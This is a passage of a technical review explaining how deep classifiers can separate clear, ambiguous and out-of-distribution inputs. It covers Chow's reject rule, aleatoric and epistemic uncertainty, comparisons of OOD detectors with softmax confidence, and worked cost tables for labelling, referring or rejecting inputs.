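# Telling clear, ambiguous and out-of-distribution inputs apart in deep classifiers

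## Three kinds of input and the words for them

A deep classifier is a neural network with many layers that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a set of sensor readings, to one class from a fixed list. Its builders train it on correctly labelled examples, then use it on unlabelled inputs. Its answer can be unreliable for two reasons. The input may be of a familiar kind but fit two classes about equally well, or it may be unlike anything in the training data. These problems need different remedies. If a classifier sorts photographs into cats and dogs, a better photograph may settle a doubtful case, but it will not help if the object is a screwdriver.

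The example throughout is a classifier with just two classes, cat and dog. Suppose someone gives it a sharp picture of a cat, a picture so blurred that the animal could be either, and a picture of a screwdriver. The two animal pictures are in-distribution (ID) inputs, meaning they are like the training data and belong to one of its classes. The sharp cat is a clear input because it fits one class well. The blurred animal is an ambiguous input because it fits two or more classes about equally well. The screwdriver is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning it is unlike the training data and, in the main case, belongs to none of the known classes.

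### Why one output cannot separate them

The network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers and transforms it layer by layer. In a late layer the numbers form the feature vector, which represents the input just before the network classifies it. The last layer then computes a weighted sum of these features for each class. Call the sums c for cat and d for dog. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities:

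p(cat) = exp(c) / (exp(c) + exp(d)) and p(dog) = exp(d) / (exp(c) + exp(d)).

The two outputs add up to one whatever the photograph shows, and the classifier names the class with the larger output, which is called the softmax confidence. No output stands for "neither", so the classifier has to label the screwdriver a cat or a dog. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), describes this as a drawback of machine-learned models generally, since they return a prediction for every input, including those they are likely to get wrong.

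Only the difference c − d affects the probabilities. A difference of 0 gives (0.5, 0.5), with cat written first, and a difference of about 4.6 gives (0.99, 0.01). In the space of feature vectors, the points where the difference is 0 form an infinite flat boundary, and the difference grows steadily with distance from it. The formula does not include a point's distance from the training photographs. The blurred animal lands on the boundary where training cats and dogs mix, and gets (0.5, 0.5). A screwdriver may land on the same boundary, far from any cat or dog, and also get (0.5, 0.5). It may just as well land far out on the cat side and get (0.99, 0.01), the same output as a clear photograph of a cat.

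Some information is lost when class scores have to add up to one. Le Capitaine and Frélicot (2012) point out in *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules* that scores computed from distances need not do so. One such score is a / (a + D²), where D is the distance from the input to a typical member of the class and a is a constant. If a is 1 and the typical cat and the typical dog are two units apart, the blurred animal halfway between them scores 0.5 for each class. A screwdriver ten units from both scores about 0.01 for each. Dividing each pair of scores by its sum turns both pairs into (0.5, 0.5).

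Sorting inputs into three groups therefore takes two scores. An ambiguity score rises as an input fits several known classes more equally, and an unfamiliarity score rises as an input looks less like the training data. To turn a score into a decision, the builder sets a threshold using a held-out set of labelled ID examples not used in training. The usual measure of how well a score separates two groups is AUROC, the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

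### From one kind of rejection to two

The idea that a classifier might decline to answer is older than deep learning by half a century. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, Chow (1957) designed a machine for reading characters through noise, with one channel for each character and a "rejection channel". The designer weights the consequences of each decision in advance, and the best system has the lowest expected loss. Chow also worked out how to minimise errors at a fixed rejection rate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. Later writers say that such a classifier abstains when it declines to give a single class label.

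Chow's rule rejects an input when the probability of its most likely class is too low, so it rejects the blurred animal. It also rejects, more or less by luck, a screwdriver to which the classifier assigns probabilities of (0.5, 0.5), but it accepts one assigned (0.99, 0.01).

The gap mattered to engineers who diagnose faults in machines. Their classes are the machine's operating modes, healthy or faulty in various ways, and nobody can collect examples of every fault beforehand. Dubuisson and Masson addressed this in a 1993 paper on decision rules with incomplete knowledge about the classes. They kept Chow's option under the name "ambiguity reject" and added a "distance reject" for inputs far from all known classes. Le Capitaine and Frélicot credit them with the first rule of this kind, which rejects an input x when f(x), the overall density of all the training classes together at x, falls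 below a threshold.

Bayes' rule shows why distance rejection adds something to Chow's rule. The probability of a class given x equals the density of that class at x, times how common the class is, divided by f(x), the overall density at x. Chow's rule uses only these class probabilities. If every class is a thousand times rarer at one point than at another, f(x) is also a thousand times smaller, so the class probabilities are the same at both points. Distance rejection uses f(x) itself, so it can tell the two points apart.

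Dubuisson later applied both options to catalytic converters in cars. Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier (1999), in *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition*, had data from only two converters, one fresh and one aged to the legal emission limit, because aging more of them took long and expensive runs on a test bench. In their illustration, a reading gets one of the two labels only if that class has a probability above 0.7, and it is distance-rejected if the density is below 0.02. Readings from a half-aged converter fall between the two classes, where there are no training data, and by law such a converter is still good. An input between two classes is thus ambiguous only if the classes overlap there. Since plain distance rejection ignores the direction in which an input differs from the training data, Boatas and colleagues also marked out one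 region for unknown converters that are presumably good and another for those worse than the legal limit. They had not yet measured false alarm rates, so the paper is better evidence that both kinds of rejection are needed than of how well they perform.

Fault diagnosis prompted similar work elsewhere, including *Detecting Novel Classes with Applications to Fault Diagnosis*, which presents a learning algorithm that rejects classes absent from training. The terms have since changed a little. Hendrickx and colleagues use "ambiguity rejection" and "novelty rejection", and list "outlier rejection" and "distance rejection" as other names for novelty rejection. Their ambiguity rejection is broader than the ambiguous inputs defined above because it also covers a model too simple for its task, such as a straight line drawn through a curved boundary. In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg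 Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) put wrong labels in the training data under ambiguity and inherently rare inputs under novelty. By their definition, a cat of a very rare breed may count as a novelty even though it is plainly a cat.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Much of the newer literature describes the same divide with the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic". *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces "aleatoric" to the Latin for a roll of the dice and "epistemic" to the Greek for knowledge. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data themselves, so more examples would not remove it, but they could reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge.

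*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with a coin flip and a Swahili word. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds both on whether the coin will land heads or tails and on whether "kichwa" means head or tail. They could look up the word in a dictionary, but no comparable source would tell them how the coin will land. The paper also shows that a single probability can't show this difference. If a coin has chance α of landing heads, averaging over one's beliefs about α gives 1/2 both when one is certain that α is 1/2 and when every α from 0 to 1 seems equally likely.

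Ambiguous inputs roughly correspond to aleatoric uncertainty and OOD inputs to epistemic uncertainty, though neither match is exact. Another million photographs would leave the blurred animal ambiguous, whereas the problem with the screwdriver is that the training data contained nothing like it.

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric depends on the classifier's input features. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes that overlap on one measurement but separate completely when a second is added. Adding the second measurement reduces aleatoric uncertainty but increases epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs needs more data. *JUCAL* (2026) also treats extra features as a practical way to reduce the "irreducible" aleatoric part. For the blurred animal, the extra feature may be a sharper photograph.

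Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, split aleatoric uncertainty into the part that completing a vague input could be expected to remove and the part that would remain. If a sharp photograph always reveals the species, all of the uncertainty behind the blurred animal's (0.5, 0.5) is removable. Their tests with a small language model support the split, at least for questions in text. The removable part distinguished damaged questions from intact ones with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for an ordinary aleatoric estimate. On AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous and unambiguous questions, the AUROCs were 0.66 and 0.50, so the ordinary estimate was no better than guessing.

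Epistemic uncertainty does not always shrink as training data accumulate. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a toy problem. Inputs are of type 0 or type 1. Every training example is of type 0, and its label is a fair coin flip. One hidden fair coin flip sets the label of every type-1 input. A classifier that has to label a type-1 input faces one bit of uncertainty, all of it epistemic, because anyone who knew the result of the hidden flip would know the label. A single type-1 example would remove this uncertainty, but no number of additional type-0 examples would reduce it.

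Young therefore separates epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data can reduce from epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere can reduce. More of the same data helps slowly when the relevant examples are rare. In a noisier version of the problem, if type-1 inputs make up one in a thousand training examples, it takes on the order of a thousand examples to reduce the uncertainty noticeably. Similarly, more examples of cats and dogs will not reduce uncertainty about screwdrivers.

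Even the word "epistemic" may not suit the screwdriver. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) distinguishes a further kind, ontological uncertainty, about whether the variables, categories and type of model are adequate. That term seems to fit better here, because the model has no class for a screwdriver and the question "cat or dog?" has no true answer that more knowledge could reveal.

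Epistemic uncertainty also affects ordinary inputs. A classifier trained on twenty photographs has a poorly placed boundary even between sharp pictures of cats and dogs. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) also notes that some researchers doubt that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be cleanly separated in large models. It is safer to use "ambiguous" and "OOD" for inputs, and "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for the sources of uncertainty about them.

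### Where the groups blur

"Clear" describes how an input relates to the classes, not whether the classifier labels it correctly, so any sorting into three groups will miss some errors. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce two mistakes by EfficientNet, an image classifier, on test photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The network labelled one "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and the other "stone wall" with 88%. Such test images resemble the training images by design, so even a perfect unfamiliarity score would not flag them.

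An input can also be ambiguous and unfamiliar at once. A fox belongs to neither class but resembles both, and the classifier may well give it (0.5, 0.5). Researchers call such cases near OOD, because they resemble the known classes, and call cases like the screwdriver far OOD. With separate scores for ambiguity and unfamiliarity, the fox can score high on both. If each input must go into only one of the three categories, the builder has to decide which category takes precedence.

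A pencil drawing of a cat is OOD in appearance if the training images are all photographs, but it still belongs to the known class "cat". Broken sensors and gradual drift in the data can also make an input look strange without changing its class. The list of classes can change too. Hüllermeier and Waegeman mention practical problems in which some classes disappear and new ones emerge, so an input that is OOD today may belong to a known class after the next round of training.

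Large pretrained models make the definition less clear. Many builders now take a network that a company has pretrained on an enormous collection of web images, keep its feature vectors, and train only a last layer on their own photographs of cats and dogs. "The training data" can then mean either the web collection or the builder's photographs. The screwdriver is absent from the photographs, but the web collection almost certainly contains thousands of screwdrivers, and the network may represent them very well. Companies often do not disclose what they collected, so outsiders cannot check whether a supposedly unfamiliar test image was in the collection.

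The workable convention is to define OOD relative to the builder's own labelled data and class list, so the screwdriver counts as OOD, as common sense suggests. This convention ignores whether an input is also unlike the pretraining data. An image from a new type of microscope may be, and its feature vector then deserves less trust than the screwdriver's. A model that answers in free text has no class list, so "out of distribution" can only mean "unlike the training data", which hardly anyone outside the company has seen.

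## Why detecting out-of-distribution inputs alone is not enough

A builder who worries about screwdrivers will probably first try an OOD detector, which computes an unfamiliarity score for each input and rejects the input if the score is too high. Researchers usually test such a detector by mixing ID test images with images from another collection and measuring how well the score separates the two. The blurred animal is ID in this test, so passing it to the classifier counts as a success, and so does passing on a sharp image of a cat that the classifier will mislabel as a dog.

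### Two ways to group the same inputs

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, divide a classifier's inputs into in-distribution (ID) inputs it classifies correctly, ID inputs it misclassifies, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, for which no available label is right. OOD detection separates the OOD inputs from all the ID inputs, but someone who wants to act only on correct labels needs to separate the correctly classified ID inputs from everything else. The two tasks conflict over the misclassified ID inputs, whose scores should be close to those of correctly classified inputs for OOD detection but far from them for catching mistakes.

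Xia and Bouganis trained ResNet-50, a common image network, on 200 classes of ImageNet (ImageNet-200) and compared softmax confidence with the energy score, a popular OOD detector. For cats and dogs, the energy score is log(exp(c) + exp(d)), and a low value suggests an OOD input. The score depends mainly on the larger of the two sums and very little on the gap between them. Sums of (5, 0.4) give a softmax confidence of 0.99 and an energy score of 5.01. Sums of (5, 5) give a confidence of 0.5 and an energy score of 5.69, so a perfectly ambiguous input looks slightly more familiar than a clear one.

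The OOD inputs were photographs of wild species from iNaturalist. Energy separated them from the ID images better than softmax confidence did. Xia and Bouganis then set each score's threshold to accept 95% of the correctly classified ID inputs. Energy accepted 31.7% of the iNaturalist photographs, close to the 33.2% for softmax confidence, but it accepted 69.8% of the misclassified ID inputs, compared with 52.1% for softmax confidence. Energy's improvement in OOD detection came mostly from giving misclassified ID inputs scores closer to those of correctly classified ones.

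Ranking misclassified ID images higher helps a score reject OOD images. A common OOD test sets the threshold to accept 95% of all ID inputs. The networks mislabelled 19% of the ID test images, so only 81 in every 100 are correct, and the test must accept at least 14 of the 19 mistakes. Softmax confidence ranks many of those mistakes low, so its threshold must drop far enough to include them, which also lets in OOD images. Energy ranks the mistakes higher, so its threshold can stay higher.

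A detector's false alarms on ID inputs can therefore be useful. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) reports that every detector it tested on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, separated OOD images from correctly classified ID images much better than from misclassified ones. The classifier had misclassified many of the ID inputs that looked OOD. Removing those false alarms would still improve the detector's score on the usual test.

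The effect on total errors depends on the mix of inputs. With 1,000 ID images and 1,000 iNaturalist photographs, at the percentages above, softmax confidence accepts 99 misclassified ID images and 332 OOD photographs, a total of 431 errors. Energy accepts 133 and 317, a total of 450. If both kinds of error are equally bad, energy is better on iNaturalist only when OOD photographs make up more than about 69% of the inputs.

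Energy does better on other OOD inputs. Averaged over the nine OOD collections in the study, it accepted 35.3% of OOD images, compared with 43.3% for softmax confidence, which puts the break-even point at about 30% OOD inputs. Most of the gain came from far OOD. Energy accepted 29% of random noise images, compared with 57% for softmax confidence, but it did worse on near OOD, accepting 69% of images from related ImageNet classes, compared with 60%. Xia and Bouganis likewise found that softmax confidence did best when ID mistakes dominated and that several OOD detectors overtook it as far OOD inputs became more common. But builders rarely know the share of OOD inputs before the classifier is in use.

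### How general the trade is

Other groups have found the same pattern with more networks and scores. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how well various scores separate correct predictions from wrong ones, without any OOD inputs. It tested six OOD methods on three network designs, using CIFAR-10 and its 100-class sibling, CIFAR-100. In all 36 comparisons, the AUROC was lower than for plain softmax confidence from an ordinary network. Some of the losses were trivial, such as 0.9309 against 0.9314, but others were severe. On one network trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.69 with ODIN, a method that rescales the class sums and slightly alters the image before scoring it. The OOD methods also did worse than softmax confidence on the full ImageNet.

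Zhu and colleagues trace the conflict to the best possible rule for each task. For catching mistakes it is Chow's rule, which accepts an input if its largest class probability is high enough. For catching OOD inputs, the best rule accepts x if

p(x | ID) / p(x | OOD) > (1 − π) / π,

where π is the share of ID inputs, and the left side compares how common x is among ID inputs with how common it is among OOD inputs. The class probabilities don't appear in it. Picture cats and dogs as two overlapping bell curves on a line. The mistakes gather where the curves cross. If the overlap is large, ID inputs are plentiful there, and a score based on density gives no warning. OOD inputs may also lie beyond either peak, where one class has a probability near 1 and Chow's rule gives no warning.

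Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021) count both kinds of error together in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*. They use "unknown" for any input that the classifier will get wrong, whether ID or OOD. They built one benchmark from CIFAR-100 and another from ImageNet, each with near and far OOD images, and compared ten methods against softmax confidence. Their main measure, AURC, is the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over every possible stopping point as inputs are accepted from most to least confident. A lower AURC is better.

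On the ImageNet benchmark, softmax confidence had an AURC of 0.586 (lower is better). Four of the five OOD methods did worse: ODIN (0.590), ReAct (0.618), OpenMax (0.621) and a version of energy with extra training on outliers (0.625). Yet OpenMax had the best AUROC of all on one of the far OOD collections, 0.88 against 0.83 for softmax confidence. Someone who chose a method by that AUROC alone would have picked one of the worst for the whole task, as measured by AURC.

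Kim and colleagues also found exceptions. Outlier exposure trains the network to give flat probabilities on images from an unrelated collection. On the CIFAR benchmark, it raised the AUROC for photographs of textures from 0.71 to 0.98. The network became worse at ranking ID mistakes, but the gain was large enough to improve the overall AURC from 0.773 to 0.740. On the ImageNet benchmark, the average ranking of ID mistakes improved as well. The harm is thus a strong tendency that depends partly on the outliers used. The best method on both benchmarks was an ensemble, which averages the outputs of five separately trained networks. Some of its advantage came from higher accuracy (79.5% against 74.4% on the CIFAR benchmark), and it takes five times as much computation to run.

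New classes are only one cause of classifier failures. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) also tested corrupted images and unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, such as breeds absent from training. Softmax confidence, plain or averaged over several randomised passes through the network, performed best or close to best on everything except new classes. OOD methods did consistently better only on far-OOD inputs.

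The Mahalanobis detector shows how uneven the results are. It scores an input by the distance from its feature vector to the nearest class centre, adjusted for the spread of the training data. On a network trained to read house numbers and then shown CIFAR-10 objects, its AURC was 0.049, slightly better than the 0.053 of softmax confidence. On in-distribution photographs from wildlife cameras, its AURC was 0.188, worse than the 0.086 of softmax confidence.

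Jaeger and colleagues also noticed that rounding can make softmax confidence look worse than it is, because very high confidences all round to exactly 1 and their order is lost. For one network on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for catching mistakes rose from 0.86 to 0.95 when they computed the probabilities with 64-bit numbers instead of the standard 32-bit ones. Since rounding can have such a large effect, it makes sense to switch to 64-bit numbers before comparing scores.

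Even a perfect OOD detector would not solve the problem, because detecting OOD inputs is different from detecting a model's errors. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) define a model's scope as the inputs it labels correctly, and argue that a monitor should reject inputs outside it. They tested six monitors and a hypothetical perfect OOD detector on 27 OOD datasets and two networks. They concluded that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by OOD detection does not identify the one that catches errors best.

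Their example of brightened photographs shows both ways a perfect detector falls short. A network labelled 93.7% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 80.4% after a moderate increase in brightness. Suppose the builder counts the brightened images as OOD and has 1,000 of each kind. A perfect OOD detector rejects all the brightened images, including 804 that the network would have labelled correctly. It accepts all the originals, including 63 that the network gets wrong. If the OOD images showed screwdrivers instead, rejecting them would lose no correct labels, since none of the network's labels could be right, but the detector would still accept the 63 mislabelled originals.

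### Ambiguous inputs that look out-of-distribution

All of these studies count mistakes, which are not quite the same as ambiguous inputs, since the classifier will label about half of the blurred animals correctly by luck. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests ambiguity more directly, using ImageNet photographs to which human annotators had given several labels, usually because one picture contains several things. Networks were much less certain about these photographs than about other ID images. Using that uncertainty to tell these photographs from OOD images gave an AUROC of only about 0.6.

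Some photographs have several right answers, while a blurred photograph of an animal has one that nobody can make out. In both cases the network divides its probability between classes, so a detector that treats low confidence as a sign of an out-of-distribution (OOD) input will confuse these photographs with real OOD inputs, such as a picture of a screwdriver.

Li and colleagues go further than the earlier critics, arguing that a classifier trained only on its known classes cannot be expected to recognise OOD inputs, because training did not require it to learn what sets those inputs apart. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The dogs' feature vectors overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

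Larger networks learn more features, which improves detection, but slowly. Li and colleagues tested how much information the features contain by training a separate linear classifier on feature vectors from both ID and real OOD inputs, though detectors don't have those OOD examples in practice. Even with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on a hard near-OOD collection was below 0.95, and ordinary detectors did worse. They call the gap between the classifier's AUROC and a perfect score irreducible, which is a little too strong because a classifier with a curved boundary might do better than a linear one.

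Adding a third class for "neither" does not reliably catch OOD inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "neither". This worked on bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines. Collecting more ID data does not help much either. In a small test with airplanes, dogs and trucks, the epistemic uncertainty of the last layer became less useful for detecting OOD inputs as the training set grew, much as Young's toy problem would suggest.

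The earlier studies had shown that OOD detectors fail to flag misclassified ID inputs. Li and colleagues add that the detectors can also fail to separate OOD inputs from ID ones, which limits three-way sorting too. If the network represents a dog exactly as it represents a cat, no unfamiliarity score computed from its features can tell them apart. Li and colleagues also tried adding a distance score to softmax confidence and found no consistent gain. But they combined the two into a single score for OOD detection, so the result is little evidence about whether keeping the scores separate would help sort inputs into three groups.

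More recent work has begun to build on the distinction. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites earlier studies to say that methods tuned for OOD detection generally do poorly at catching mistakes. Engineers working on camera-based aircraft landing have taken up the idea of model scope. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adopts Guérin and colleagues' definition and describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for a model's errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses a narrower test, which discards a prediction if the network's internal representation lacks the features on which its output normally relies. An input can pass that test and still get a wrong answer, so the two papers use almost the same term for different things.

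### Confident answers to unfamiliar inputs

Despite its good results, softmax confidence used alone fails in the opposite way, by accepting OOD inputs on which the network is confident. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet networks using softmax confidence and three similar scores computed from the network's outputs. With thresholds that accepted 95% of ID images, the four scores accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average. On photographs of striped textures, they did about as well as guessing. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another did worse, accepting more than 92% of examples from a question-answering task as ID.

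*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that high confidence far from the training data is built into a very common kind of network. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network built from ReLUs and weighted sums divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every class sum is a linear function of the input. Multiplying an input by larger and larger factors moves it outwards in a straight line. Because the number of regions is finite, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there, the difference between the class sums changes at a constant rate, so it grows without limit and one softmax output approaches 1, unless two classes have exactly the same slope.

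Suppose that in the outermost region the difference c − d equals the factor. Confidence is then 0.73 at a factor of 1, 0.993 at 5 and 0.99995 at 10, so no threshold below 1 will catch every such input. Rescaling all the class sums by a constant is a common way to lower confidence, but confidence still approaches 1 at larger factors.

The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum, which limits how far an image can be brightened. It is more relevant to inputs without fixed limits, such as some sensor readings. For images, the evidence is experimental, including the results from Li and colleagues.

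Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with older radial basis function networks, which compute their class sums from distances to the training examples. Far from all the training examples, every sum shrinks towards zero, so the class probabilities become nearly equal. Hein and colleagues also propose training ReLU networks to give equal probabilities on noise images, and report that this lowers confidence on noise and on many unrelated images with little change in accuracy on ordinary inputs.

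Either remedy would help the cat-and-dog classifier reject the screwdriver, but not tell it apart from the blurred animal, because the classifier would now predict (0.5, 0.5) for both. Outlier exposure has the same side effect. These methods make unfamiliar inputs look ambiguous, which is fine for a system that only has to decide when to decline to predict.

### Whether the reason for a rejection matters

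Many systems handle ambiguous and OOD inputs the same way, and this is the best objection to sorting inputs into three groups. Xia and Bouganis note that researchers often want to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty when the classifier is in use, to tell ambiguous inputs from OOD ones, but that confusing the two may do no harm if the system rejects both. For example, a clinic that sends every doubtful scan to the same specialist needs to separate the scans the classifier will get right from all the rest. Labelling why a scan is doubtful would not help the clinic, and would add another decision that could be wrong.

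The objection is sound in that a three-way split is useful only if the system would treat an ambiguous input differently from an OOD one. But a plain OOD detector is inadequate even when there are only two groups, because it puts the classifier's ID mistakes in the same group as its correct predictions. Using two scores can also still help. Xia and Bouganis combine softmax confidence with a score computed from the features, and get a better single decision.

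Even then, the gain from telling ambiguous inputs apart from out-of-distribution ones may be modest. Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier rejects 100 photographs, of which 60 show blurred animals and 40 show other objects. A new photograph costs 1 unit and always resolves a blurred case, while a human reviewer costs 5 units and can resolve any case. Sending everything to the reviewer costs 500 units. Requesting a new photograph every time, then sending the 40 unresolved cases to the reviewer, costs 100 + 200 = 300. With perfect sorting, only the 60 blurred cases need new photographs and the other 40 go straight to the reviewer, which costs 60 + 200 = 260. Of the 240 units saved, 200 come from trying a new photograph first and only 40 from knowing which cases are blurred.

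If a new photograph costs 4 units, asking for one every time costs 400 + 200 = 600, more than sending everything to the reviewer. Perfect sorting costs 240 + 200 = 440, so the cheaper remedy is now worth using only if the classifier can identify the inputs that a new photograph would help.

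## Choosing what to do with each kind of input

A three-way split is useful only if ambiguous and OOD inputs lead to different actions, so it makes sense to decide on the actions before choosing any scores.

### The available actions

For a clear input, the classifier gives the label. For an ambiguous one, it can report the two or three likely classes, ask for a better picture or refer the input to a person. The best choice depends on the user and on the cause of the doubt. A landlord who bans all pets can act on the answer "cat or dog". If the doubt comes from blur, a new photograph helps, provided the animal is still there. Taking more readings is easier when the subject changes slowly. A catalytic converter can take more than 80,000 kilometres to age, so Boatas and colleagues planned to base decisions on sequences of readings instead of single ones.

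A person helps most when they know or can see something that the classifier can't. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) showed 198 people wildlife-camera photographs that their model was too uncertain to label, and asked whether each contained an animal. Without seeing the model's guess, people were right on 66% of the photographs where that guess was correct, but on only about 50% of those where it was wrong, no better than chance. A reviewer who gets the same blurred picture may do no better than the classifier.

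An OOD input has no correct label to report. The classifier can reject it as unknown and save it for a person to label later. If the classifier controls a machine, the machine may also have to fall back to a safe state. For example, a driverless car might pull over and park.

*Optimal Decision Rule with Class-Selective Rejection and Performance Constraints* gives a general framework for choosing what to do with each input. The designer specifies the costs, the permitted decisions and any limits on performance, then derives the best rule from them. The permitted decisions can include assigning an input to a set of classes, such as "cat or dog".

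### Chow's rule

Chow's rule covers the simplest case, with no OOD inputs and only one alternative to giving a label. Suppose a correct label costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and rejecting the input costs c. If the most likely class has probability p, giving its label costs 1 − p on average. The classifier should therefore give the label when 1 − p is less than c, which means when

p > 1 − c.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example of a rejection cost of 0.2, which gives a threshold of 0.8. The decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, so the classifier only has to put p on the correct side of the threshold. If p is exactly 0.8, both actions have the same expected cost, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) notes that either choice is optimal.

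A classifier will never reject an input if the rejection penalty c is too high. With two classes, the larger probability is at least 0.5, so the expected loss from choosing the more probable label is at most 0.5, and any c above that rules out rejection. With M classes, the limit is 1 − 1/M, as Boatas and colleagues point out.

Chow's rule assumes that the class probabilities are accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when they contain estimation errors, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If the network tends to be overconfident about dogs, for example, the builder might require a probability of 0.9 for "dog" and only 0.8 for "cat".

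### Costs for three actions

To handle OOD inputs, *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) sets separate costs for rejecting an ID input, labelling an OOD input and rejecting an OOD input. Its model has only one kind of rejection. The best rule for this model (covered in a later section) becomes Chow's rule when there are no OOD inputs. Separating referral from rejection requires two more costs, for referring an ID input and for referring an OOD input. The following values are only an illustration.

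| Action | Cost if the input is ID | Cost if the input is OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Give the label | 0 if right, 10 if wrong | 20 |
| Refer with a shortlist | 1 | 8 |
| Reject as unknown | 4 | 1 |

Referring the screwdriver to a reviewer with the shortlist "cat or dog" wastes their time and may mislead them. Rejecting the blurred animal as unknown does less harm than a wrong label, but it loses the information that the animal is a cat or a dog.

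Let q be the probability that the input is OOD, and let p be the probability of the most likely class if the input is ID. The average costs are

label: 10(1 − q)(1 − p) + 20q

refer: (1 − q) + 8q = 1 + 7q

reject: 4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q.

The classifier takes the action with the lowest average cost. For three photographs, the costs are:

| Photograph | q | p | Label | Refer | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
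| Sharp cat | 0.01 | 0.98 | **0.40** | 1.07 | 3.97 |
| Blurred animal | 0.02 | 0.55 | 4.81 | **1.14** | 3.94 |
| Screwdriver | 0.7 | 0.97 | 14.09 | 5.90 | **1.90** |

The sharp cat and the screwdriver have almost the same p, so Chow's rule would label both. In the table, rejecting the ambiguous input (the blurred animal) as unknown gives a loss 2.80 higher than referring it, and referring the out-of-distribution input (the screwdriver) gives a loss 4.00 higher than rejecting it.

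If q is 0, labelling has an expected loss of 10(1 − p) and referring has a loss of 1. These are equal at p = 0.9, which is Chow's threshold when the loss from a referral is a tenth of the loss from an error. Referring and rejecting have the same expected loss when 1 + 7q = 4 − 3q, so the classifier should switch from referring to rejecting as q rises past 0.3. This threshold does not depend on p, because neither action commits the classifier to a single label.

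Even a small chance that the input is OOD raises the threshold for giving a label. At q = 0.02, p has to exceed about 0.92, and at q = 0.05, about 0.96. Once q passes 1/13 (about 0.077), referral is the better choice even if p is 1. With these costs, every photograph with q between 0.077 and 0.3 goes to a reviewer. Some will have a confident label, such as "cat" at 0.99, and the reviewer then has to check whether the picture shows a cat or dog at all.

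Both switch points depend on the costs. At q = 0, the threshold for p is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of referring an ID input to the cost of a wrong label. If a wrong label costs 50 instead of 10, the threshold rises from 0.9 to 0.98. If a wrong label still costs 10 but scarce reviewers raise the cost of referring an ID input from 1 to 3, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.7.

The threshold for rejecting an input instead of referring it depends on the loss from each kind of mistake. Rejecting an ID input adds 3 more loss than referring it, and referring an OOD input adds 7 more than rejecting it, so the threshold is an OOD probability of 3/(3 + 7) = 0.3. If the reviewer can spot a screwdriver at a glance, so that the loss from referring it is 2 instead of 8, the threshold rises to 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. If the loss from rejecting an ID input is no greater than the loss from referring it, the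 threshold falls to 0, and the builder can drop referral and use only two groups.

Costs are harder to choose in real applications. Franc and colleagues note that they often come in different units, and it is not obvious how to weigh a missed diagnosis against ten minutes of a specialist's time. People may also disagree about who should decide. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians who prescribe drugs and asked who should set the confidence level below which an AI prescriber must hand a case to a clinician. No answer received a majority, and only 5% chose the AI company.

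### Why q is rarely known

The calculation treats q as a known number, but a builder can seldom work it out. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is OOD are

q / (1 − q) = (share of OOD inputs / share of ID inputs) × (how common x is among OOD inputs / how common x is among ID inputs).

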